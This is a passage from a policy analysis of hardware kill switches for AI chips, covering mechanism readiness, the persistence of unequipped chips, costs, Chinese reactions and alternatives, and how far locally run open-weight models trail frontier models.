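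Owners would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require them to, or make future chip purchases easier to approve for owners who do. A manufacturer could make installation a condition of the warranty. Attestation would then confirm that the owner had installed the update. These incentives would work on companies that expect to buy more chips, but not on smugglers, who have no warranty.

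### Ansari's readiness ratings

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-point scale and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Export controls, inspections of data centres |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software |
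| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Off-switches in the chip, remote disablement, metering on the chip |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Networking limits built into chips |

Remote disablement has a second rating, "speculative", for its political prospects. The rating for metering also matters because every licence switch needs a meter.

Ansari does not rate Petrie's firmware design separately, but rates the closest entry, attestation that builds on current chips' security features, as near-term. A basic switch might therefore arrive well before one that could support a treaty. Ansari's main worry is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature, and that developing them could take about as long as chipmaking remains concentrated in a few firms and countries.

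### What happens to the old chips

The importance of chips without a switch depends on how fast new chips outnumber them. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a dataset from a research institute that tracks the industry, shows computing capacity growing 2.6-fold a year as of November 2026. If that growth continued, every new chip had a switch and no old chips were retired, the share of capacity without a switch after *t* years would be 1/2.6^*t*. The table adds two less favourable cases.

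| Years after the change | 2.6-fold growth, every new chip equipped | 2-fold growth, every new chip equipped | 2.6-fold growth, 5% of new capacity unequipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 42% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| 4 | 2% | 6% | 7% |

Slower growth is quite possible. The capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

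At the current rate, four years looks like a cautious estimate for deployment if the aim is to cover most computing power. But new chips take time to replace old designs. According to Epoch AI's sales estimates, NVIDIA sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, when the chip first appeared, and 215,000 of the older A100s. The H100 did not outsell the A100 until the second quarter of 2023, and A100 sales continued until the end of that year. A similar changeover would add perhaps a year to the figures in the table.

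More chips without kill switches will also be sold while the new hardware is being developed. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the capacity without kill switches will be about 4 times its end-of-2026 level by mid-2028 and about 46 times that level by the end of 2030. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider mechanisms that work with existing chips especially valuable.

The old chips' share falls only because new chips add to the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Owners have good reason to keep them. CNAS (2026) cites analyses showing that renting an H100 now costs more than it did several years ago because demand has grown faster than supply.

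The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. If the stock grew 2.6-fold, it would reach about 39 million by the end of the year. Those chips could all still be working when they make up only 2% of the world's total capacity.

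Ten thousand H100s running at full speed can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, and 39 million H100-equivalents would make 3,900 such groups. Someone could therefore use old chips to exceed a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP for as long as the chips lasted, if they could gather enough of them in one place.

Old chips would be much less useful for frontier training, because it keeps getting larger. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and lists one with 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. If the trend continued, the largest data centre would have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, roughly five times the capacity of all the chips that existed at the end of 2026. This is a long extrapolation, but even with much slower growth, old chips would fall far short of what frontier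 training needs.

A model that was at the frontier in 2026 would still be within their reach, probably at a lower cost. In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that once someone has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more and more groups find it worth acquiring.

A kill switch in new chips would hardly affect a group that needs only a few. Chinese universities already buy restricted chips in small numbers. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's China Problem Deepens as Blacklisted, PLA-Linked University Acquires H200 Chips* describes records, found by Reuters, that one university with military ties bought two NVIDIA H200s, which are newer than the H100, for about $123,000 in October 2026. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September.

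In January, the first university's cybersecurity school had also arranged to rent two servers with eight H200s each to train existing models further. Eight H100s would be about one five-millionth of the world's capacity at the end of 2026. No realistic replacement programme would make so few chips hard to find.

### What a switch would cost, and who would pay

The extra circuits would be cheap. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Epoch AI puts the price of the finished chip at about $25,000, and even at that price the blocks' share would be only $125. If hardening tripled the size of each block, their share would rise to $375.

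No published estimate seems to exist for the cost of designing and testing Petrie's blocks. The closest figure is for a sealed guard processor like flexHEG's. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a three-year research programme with public backing that would cost around $30 million. Spread over the 3.6 million or so H100s and H200s that NVIDIA sold up to the end of 2024, that would have been about $8 per chip. But the programme would stop at a mature prototype, and chip firms would still have to adapt it to their products, test it and manufacture it. O'Gara and colleagues think such features might add only a small percentage to the price of a leading chip, because these chips are already so expensive.

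The licensing system would also have running costs, and there seems to be no published estimate of those either. Computers can sign licences cheaply, so most of the money would probably go on staff to check applicants, investigate missing chips and deal with licences that fail to arrive. Petrie suggests chip makers could deliver the licences through their existing servers, but would leave someone else to decide who gets one, since a chip maker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. A government authoriser would have to pay its staff from taxes or charge chip owners a fee.

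Wrongful shutdowns could easily cost more than the hardware. An H100 bought for $25,000 that lasts five years costs its owner about $14 a day. If a mistake stopped 100,000 of them, the owner would lose about $1.4 million a day on idle chips, not counting the building, the other equipment and any lost customers. The owner would bear the whole loss unless the law made the authoriser pay compensation.

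O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms could disrupt training in a large cluster even if they are rare for any one chip. If each chip stopped by mistake once every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 mistaken stops a day, and each could interrupt a training run.

### Chinese suspicion and Chinese chips

Buyers may distrust a kill switch before anyone has built one. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to stay below American export limits. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. NVIDIA denied that its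 chips had backdoors or kill switches.

NVIDIA had a lot of business at stake. It had written off $4.5 billion when the US government halted H20 sales that April, and had just received permission to resume them. Thubron reports in *China summons Nvidia over potential security concerns in H20 chips* that the company was believed to have ordered another 300,000 H20s that week to meet Chinese demand.

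China later restricted purchases of the more powerful H200, which President Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let NVIDIA sell there. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that in January officials told companies to pause their orders, then to buy only when "necessary", for example for university research. Security concerns kept the chips out of the armed forces, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies.

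The number of sales NVIDIA lost because of fears about shutdown is hard to estimate, because Chinese officials also wanted to protect their own chip industry. They considered requiring H200 buyers to purchase a certain share of domestic chips. Some large companies still wanted American chips. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had received approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s in 2026.

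Chinese-made accelerators are the main alternative for buyers who distrust American ones, and American rules would not require a kill switch in them. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that Huawei sold about 112,500 of its Ascend AI chips in the first quarter of 2024. Together they had the computing power of 45,000 H100s. NVIDIA sold about 550,000 H100s and H200s in the same quarter.

By November 2026, Huawei had an Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI also estimates that China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, counting the chips it makes itself. The Decoder reported in January that Chinese firms could make chips for inference but lacked the technology to train large models.

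Experts disagree about how quickly this will change. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is "generations behind" in key areas and another that some Chinese chips are close to matching recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation. A kill switch that Chinese buyers saw as a threat could have a similar effect.

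The last column of the table of old chips shows why even a modest Chinese chip industry matters. If 5% of new capacity had no switch, the share of total capacity without one would never fall below 5%. These chips would also be new, and a government or large company could gather them in one data centre much more easily than it could collect old chips from scattered owners. Only an agreement that China joined could bring them under a similar system.

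### Could verified chips reach more buyers?

Supporters of built-in controls argue that such controls could increase chip sales. Officials block exports partly because they cannot control chips after export, so they might approve more sales of chips that they could check and disable. In 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise better access to export markets to firms that added certain security features, for example by agreeing not to extend controls to more countries or by approving more sales to lower-risk Chinese customers. CNAS expected the prospect of recovering lost sales to motivate firms without any public spending. IFP also thinks verified chips could be exported widely, but doubts that companies would develop the technology soon enough without a public programme.

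The argument is most convincing for countries that are neither America's rivals nor its close allies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The United States could respond by restricting sales to Malaysia. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if officials could reliably locate chips and deactivate those that reached a forbidden country, companies might be able to keep selling to countries like Malaysia. An honest Malaysian data centre operator might well accept a kill switch if it couldn't buy chips without one.

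Sales to China are a harder case. O'Gara and colleagues think officials might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before removing existing controls. American policy has also weakened the incentive CNAS had in mind. According to Cybernews, Trump allowed H200 sales on condition that American customers had enough of the chips and NVIDIA handed over 25% of the revenue. Neither condition involves a kill switch, so NVIDIA can already sell powerful chips in China without developing one.

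## How capable models fit on a home computer, and how far they trail

The better the models people can run on their own machines, the less a kill switch in data-centre chips can limit. A home computer needs enough memory to hold a model's weights and must read them fast enough to produce answers at a useful speed.

### Memory and speed

The memory for the weights is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

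Storing 32 billion weights at the traditional 16 bits each takes 64 GB, twice the 32 GB on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. At 4 bits each, the weights take 16 GB and fit on the card.

The model also needs memory for its record of the conversation, known as the key-value cache. In a 2025 study of what gaming cards can run, Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for this cache in a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GB for supporting software. With those allowances, the RTX 5090 can hold a 4-bit model with about 40 billion weights, and the older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, can hold one with about 27 billion. Models that reason at length before answering may write 20,000 tokens. The cache would then grow to about 16 GB, which would cut the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion weights. Some techniques make the cache smaller.

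Speed also depends mainly on memory. When a model writes for a single user, fetching the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the highest possible speed is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data memory can deliver each second, which is about 1,800 GB on the RTX 5090 and about 90 GB for ordinary desktop memory. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a sparse model uses only some of them. The table compares a dense model of 32 billion weights with a sparse one that uses 3 billion per token.

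| Model | Data read per token | Top speed on the gaming card | Top speed from desktop memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16 bits | 64 GB | Does not fit | 1.4 tokens a second |
| Dense, 4 bits | 16 GB | 113 tokens a second | 5.6 tokens a second |
| Sparse, 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 1,200 tokens a second | 60 tokens a second |

Real speeds are lower because software never uses the full bandwidth and also has to read the cache. But people read only about five words a second, so the sparse model would be comfortable to use even at half its top speed on a desktop with no graphics card.

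A desktop without a GPU is much worse at reading long prompts, because reading them takes a lot of arithmetic. A model that uses 3 billion weights per token performs about 6 billion operations for each token it reads. If the desktop's processor managed 500 billion operations a second, a 20,000-token prompt would take four minutes to read.

Long reasoning also takes time. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini, a sparse model small enough for a laptop, wrote about 152,000 tokens per task in the firm's main set of tests (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). The model runs half its layers three times for each token, so a desktop processor would probably have to read about 2.7 GB per token at 4 bits. At the resulting top speed of 33 tokens a second, each task would take an hour and a quarter.

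Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote about 110,000 tokens per task. That would take at least four and a half hours with the model running from desktop memory, but as little as 14 minutes on the gaming card. Hosted copies took 38 minutes, so one user with a good gaming card may not lose any speed by running the model at home.

### How developers shrink models

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each block. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of the block's 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The scales also take up space, and Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per weight for a typical 4-bit model instead of 0.5.

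Each result in a model is a sum of thousands of products, so many of the rounding errors cancel out. At 4 bits per weight, the model usually loses little quality. A model with 32 billion weights at 4 bits takes as much memory as one with 8 billion at 16 bits, and the larger model is normally much better. Below about 3 bits the errors grow quickly, since 2 bits leave only four possible values.

Some users accept that loss to run a much larger model. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model for a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory in May 2026 was DeepSeek V4 Flash, with many of its weights compressed to 2 bits. Willison (2026) notes that a version from the end of July has 304 billion parameters and takes 167 GB as released. That is too large for the laptop, but at an average of 2.5 bits per weight it would take 95 GB.

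Sparse models save time reading weights, but they don't save memory. Each layer contains many small groups of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The computer still has to store all the experts, because the router may pick different ones for the next token. A sparse model is generally better than a dense model that uses the same number of weights per token, but worse than a dense model with the same total number of weights.

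Sparse models can need more memory than dense ones to perform as well, as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family shows. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), the dense model with 27 billion weights scored 42 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. A sparse model with 35 billion weights, of which it used 3 billion per token, scored 37. Matching the dense model took a sparse one with 122 billion weights and more than four times the memory. A later sparse model, Inkling 2 Mini, has 26 billion weights and uses 3.1 billion different ones per token. It scored the same as the dense Qwen3.8 27B, although it wrote 38% more tokens to do so.

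A gaming PC can also run a sparse model by splitting it between the graphics card's memory and the computer's main memory. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) tried Strata, free software that runs an Alibaba model with 125 billion parameters on a card with only 12 GB. Strata keeps the most frequently used experts on the card and normally keeps the full set in main memory, which must be at least 32 GB. A lookup table of about 29 GB stays on the solid-state drive. The project reports 50 to 90 tokens a second. Hackaday had trouble installing Strata, and the model confused facts about who founded the website, but it was better at finding faults in code.

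Distillation improves a small model by training it on a stronger model's outputs. These can be complete answers, including the reasoning that led to them, or the probabilities that the stronger model gives to each possible next token. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B that it had trained on answers from its own, much larger R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, this version scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 47% for Alibaba's version. Both versions have the same number of weights, so they run on the same hardware.

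A small model can store fewer facts, and better reasoning does not make up for the missing ones. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B matched a medium-effort version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on its overall index, but scored −42 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, against −10 for GPT-5. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights scored −30. Towards AI's *TAI #208* describes a similar weakness in Google's Gemma 4 12B, which takes about 6.7 GB at 4 bits per weight and suits laptops with 16 GB of memory. It recommends Gemma for jobs such as inspecting private documents, where the user supplies the facts. A web search can also supply missing facts, if the model runs one when it needs to.

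### Epoch AI's comparison on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that run on a single gaming card trailed the frontier. It considered open-weight models, each of which would fit entirely on the best NVIDIA gaming card of its time with its weights stored at 4 bits each. It fitted one straight line to the scores of the best of these models over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, then measured the lag as the average distance in time between the two lines.

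The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, which partly overlaps with those two tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

To illustrate these averages, the table pairs small models in Epoch AI's data with earlier frontier models that had similar scores on GPQA-Diamond.

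| Small model | Score | Earlier frontier model | Score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Medium, 14B (April 2024) | 33% | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 31% | 10 months |
| Phi 4, 15B (December 2024) | 57.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 54% | 6 months |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B (January 2025) | 62% | o1-mini (September 2024) | 60% | 4 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 74% | o1 (December 2024) | 75% | 7 months |

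In July 2025, the best small model was still well behind the frontier, where xAI's Grok 4 scored 87%.

The study could have overstated the lag by excluding models that need main memory as well as the card's, such as the one Strata runs. Epoch AI thought that including them would reduce the lag modestly. The study could also have understated the lag, because many scores came from models at their normal precision and the size limits left room for only 8,000 tokens of conversation, which is too little for many reasoning tasks.

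### Small models in late 2026

By April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B had matched the medium-effort version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the lag was eight months at most. Both models scored 42, while the best models of any kind at the time scored 57.

The lag is longer on a broader measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In data Epoch AI published in 2026, a hosted version of Alibaba's sparse model with 35 billion weights, from February 2026, scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier in April 2025, scored 147.3. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but on the best estimate the small model had not yet caught up.

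Small models have kept improving since then. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks them on its Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general ability based on its tests. The table adds the memory each model would need at 4 bits per weight and its top speed on a desktop without a GPU.

| Model | Progress Index | Memory at 4 bits | Top speed from desktop memory |
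|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 306 | 16.5 GB | 5 tokens a second |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest effort | 303 | 13.5 GB | 7 tokens a second |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 281 | 18 GB | 45 tokens a second |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 263 | 3.5 GB | 26 tokens a second |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 261 | 18 GB | 60 tokens a second |
| Gemma 4 31B | 254 | 15 GB | 6 tokens a second |

The two best models are dense and need a good graphics card to run at a reasonable speed. K2 Horizon 7B ranks above Gemma 4 31B, which was one of the two leading models of its size in April. K2 Horizon 7B has less than a quarter as many weights and would fit in the memory of many phones.

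On the November 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, Inkling 2 Mini, Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B all scored 20. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Luna, which is far from the company's strongest model, scored 28 and cost $0.15 per task, compared with $0.59 for a hosted copy of Inkling 2 Mini. People who only want good answers at a low price therefore have little reason to run a small model at home, unlike those who want to avoid the developer's rules or supervision.

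Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gave Inkling Small, a model with 276 billion parameters, a score of 40 in July. The same model scored 13 on the November version, according to figures in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The drop reflects harder tests, but the November score also shows that models for laptops and gaming cards had overtaken a model about ten times their size within four months.

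### Reasons the real gap may be wider

**Training for the test.** Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on the benchmark's questions or similar ones. Epoch AI warned that small open models were especially likely to be optimised this way. The analysis *how far behind are open models* (2026) looked for signs of this in 17 benchmarks by comparing public ones with private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. For each benchmark, it recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed a given score. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

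Two problems may exaggerate the gap between open-weight and closed models on private tests. People who run these tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and those companies sometimes run them badly. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some of the tests, because OpenAI had access to part of one and others had been exposed to developers through those developers' online services.

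These figures are for open-weight models of any size, including many that need data-centre hardware. A model that fits on a gaming card can't be better than the best of them, so it should be at least as far behind. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's estimates of 6 to 7 months for gaming cards, the lag would be about a year. That is close to Epoch's 12-month estimate from LM Arena, which has no fixed list of questions to train on.

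**Long tasks.** Small differences in reliability matter more when an AI agent carries out many steps. Suppose a small model completes 99% of steps correctly and a frontier model 99.9%. On single questions they would score almost the same. On a 100-step task that allows no mistakes, the small model would succeed 37% of the time and the frontier model 90%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which reduces the difference.

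The evidence on agent tasks is mixed. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index for agents, while GPT-5 at medium effort, by then eight months old, scored 46. The small model had made up more ground there than in factual knowledge. But the best small models scored only 20 on the harder November index, much of which also consists of agent tasks. Its nine parts, listed in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, include software engineering, automating business software and scientific work in a terminal. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for software. The company's model completed 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, according to the report, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters.

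**Teams of agents.** A company with a data centre can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A home computer can run only a few, because each copy needs its own cache even if they share the weights. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a 4-bit model with 32 billion weights leaves room on an RTX 5090 for only one conversation of 8,000 tokens. If Qwen3.8 27B needed 14 minutes for each task, a single card working on one at a time would take nearly ten days to finish 1,000. Newer models with smaller caches could do several tasks at a time, but still far fewer than a data centre. Benchmarks that give each model one task at a time do not measure the data centre's advantage.

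**Memory prices.** An RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 at the time of Epoch AI's study. Memory has since become more expensive, which raises the price of gaming cards, laptops and phones. This could slow the spread of capable home machines, but it does not affect machines people already own, and better models can make up for unchanged hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, while the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index of that time. If 47 was the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash before compression, the compressed copy on the laptop would have scored somewhat lower, though probably still far above the 2024 model.

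### Will diminishing returns close the gap?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. Their argument starts from the way a language model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its errors as loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The paper uses this relationship between loss and training computation, *C*, in FLOP:

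loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^−0.155

No amount of training can reduce the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much computation reduces the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 30%, so each further tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leading company whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold each year. For both, cheaper hardware multiplies the computation per dollar by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective each year. The small developer's effective computation therefore grows almost fourfold a year, and the leader's fourteenfold. Putting these figures into the formula gives the following results.

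| Years after the start | How many times more the leader spends | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks even though its spending keeps growing. The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent that describes how loss falls with computation. With an older estimate of that exponent, the peak would come after about ten years.

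A second calculation better fits home users, who run models but do not train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. A user with a fixed budget could then run an effectively nine times larger model each year. The best amount of training computation grows with roughly the square of a model's size, so this would be like an 81-fold increase in training computation. The user could soon run the best model available, and the gap would disappear.

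This assumption fits hosted services better than home computers. A company can offer a very large sparse model cheaply by sharing its hardware among many customers, but the same model might not fit in a laptop's memory. In the paper's data, the gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by number of parameters instead, the gap looked constant or growing, but they called the data inconclusive.

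The theory also assumes that every model learns from the same fixed body of human text. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A model trained this way can learn things that are rare or absent in human text. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions may not hold for such training, or for models trained on data made by other models. It also warns that a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, arithmetic makes up very little of human text, so a model that couldn't add would have only a slightly higher loss than one that could. In competitive settings such as games, a small advantage may decide who wins.

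Results since the paper show little sign of diminishing returns at the frontier. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 147 for o3 in April 2025, or about 10 points a year. GPT-5.5 reached 158 in April 2026, a gain of 11 points in one year. The index does not measure loss, so this steady rise does not refute the formula, but it suggests that frontier models' advantage in useful abilities need not shrink as their advantage in loss does.

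The time lag has not shrunk lately either. In the summer of 2025, models for gaming cards looked as if they might catch up, because their LM Arena scores were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. But Epoch AI found that open-weight models of all sizes trailed by four months on average between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The analysis of private and public benchmarks found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Distillation helps small models keep pace because it can pass on skills that a larger model gained through reinforcement learning, but it cannot begin until that model exists.

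Even if the lag stays constant, any particular ability will eventually reach home computers. If a frontier model gained a dangerous ability in December 2026 and small models stayed about a year behind, a model that runs on a gaming card would have it around the end of 2027. Abilities that depend on wide factual knowledge or on many copies working together would probably take longer. Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which only large organisations have the strongest abilities a "governance window", and suggest using it to test those abilities and design safeguards before everyone has them.

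## Whether kill switches could cover consumer devices

If dangerous abilities eventually reach home computers, a government might want a kill switch in those machines too. It would have to meet four requirements that are much easier to meet in a data centre:

- It must stop forbidden AI work without stopping games, video calls and office software.
- It must work on devices that are rarely or never online.
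- Every maker of graphics chips, main processors and phones must include it.
- It must reach the devices that people already own, or wait for them to wear out.

### How many capable devices there are

Figures for gaming PCs give a rough minimum. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, had 43.5 million users online at once on 11 October 2026, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam hits new all-time high of over 43 million concurrent users* (2026). Its owner, Valve, surveys users' hardware every month. The table multiplies those 43.5 million users by the survey shares reported in a Chinese news article, IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), and leaves out less common memory sizes.

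| Graphics memory | Share in October | Share in November | Machines, October share | Machines, November share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 26.9% | 35.0% | 11.7 million | 15.2 million |
| 12 GB | 12.9% | 20.8% | 5.6 million | 9.1 million |
| 16 GB | 26.4% | 17.1% | 11.5 million | 7.4 million |
| 24 GB | 5.4% | 2.3% | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
| Total | 71.6% | 75.2% | 31.1 million | 32.7 million |

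Nearly a tenth of gamers cannot have swapped their 16 GB cards for other sizes within a month, so most of the change probably comes from how Steam measures memory. Valve admitted earlier in the year that its survey had misreported some cards' memory, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026). In August, Lilly suspected another anomaly (*Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, 2026). The total is steadier. All of these machines could hold K2 Horizon 7B, but only the 24 GB cards comfortably fit a dense model with 27 billion weights.

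The real number of capable machines is much higher, because most gamers are not online at the same time and many computers do not have Steam. Wccftech's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%* (2026) reports that Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, expects 183 million desktop graphics cards to be in use by 2029. In *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, Peddie (2026) forecasts 3 billion PC GPUs of all kinds, most of them integrated graphics, which share a chip or package with the computer's main processor.

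Apple has more than 2.5 billion active devices across all its product lines, including watches, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026). TechRadar's *Your next device will be an AI PC* (2026) reports that Intel predicted about 130 million of the 260 million PCs shipped in 2026 would have built-in circuits for AI. Intel sells processors for these PCs, so its forecast may be optimistic. PCs without those circuits can also run small models.

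### Telling AI from other work

The closest precedent is NVIDIA's attempt to stop people from using gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency. In February 2021, NVIDIA announced that software for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The company said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent owners from removing the limit (TweakTown, *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*).

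The limiter could single out Ethereum mining because the network accepted results from only one calculation, Ethash, so every miner's card did the same unusual work. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limiter responded only to Ethash and similar algorithms. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reports that a tester found the card still mined some other currencies at full speed. NVIDIA later accidentally removed the limit on some machines by releasing a driver meant for developers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

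AI has no equivalent of Ethash. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and so do many programs that nobody wants to stop. Games use neural networks to sharpen images, phones to improve photographs, and video-call software to remove background noise. A user could also rearrange a language model's calculations and still get useful answers, whereas a miner who changed Ethash would have earned nothing. The throttles that Ma and Forzani tested come closer to singling out language models, but they cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

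Halving the speed also made more sense for mining than it would for AI. A miner earns half as much from a half-speed card and so may not buy one, but someone using a model to write a fraudulent email only has to wait a little longer. A limit on AI would have to be much harsher to deter misuse, and each false alarm would then do more harm to an honest user.

### Limiting the amount of computation

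A switch could limit how much computation a device does without permission, regardless of the type of work. This would help only if harmful uses needed more computation than legitimate ones. Prateek Puri of RAND examined that question in *Small models, big threats* (January 2026), which studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. People can increasingly run models of this size on cheap hardware.

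Puri first measured how quickly models were shrinking, using a public Hugging Face leaderboard with scores for more than 5,000 open models. Puri averaged each model's results on six benchmarks, then found the 25th-percentile size of the models that had beaten a given score by a given date. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The trend was similar on each benchmark.

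The highest score on the leaderboard was only 52%, and the paper's references suggest the data date from about May 2025. The models were therefore much weaker than those of late 2026. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests.

Puri then estimated how much computation four kinds of harm would take: email fraud, fraud with cloned voices, fake sexual images used for extortion, and political disinformation. Puri based the scale of each on reports of real cases or of the wider problem. For disinformation, the study used a campaign about Brexit that produced roughly 65,000 posts in two weeks.

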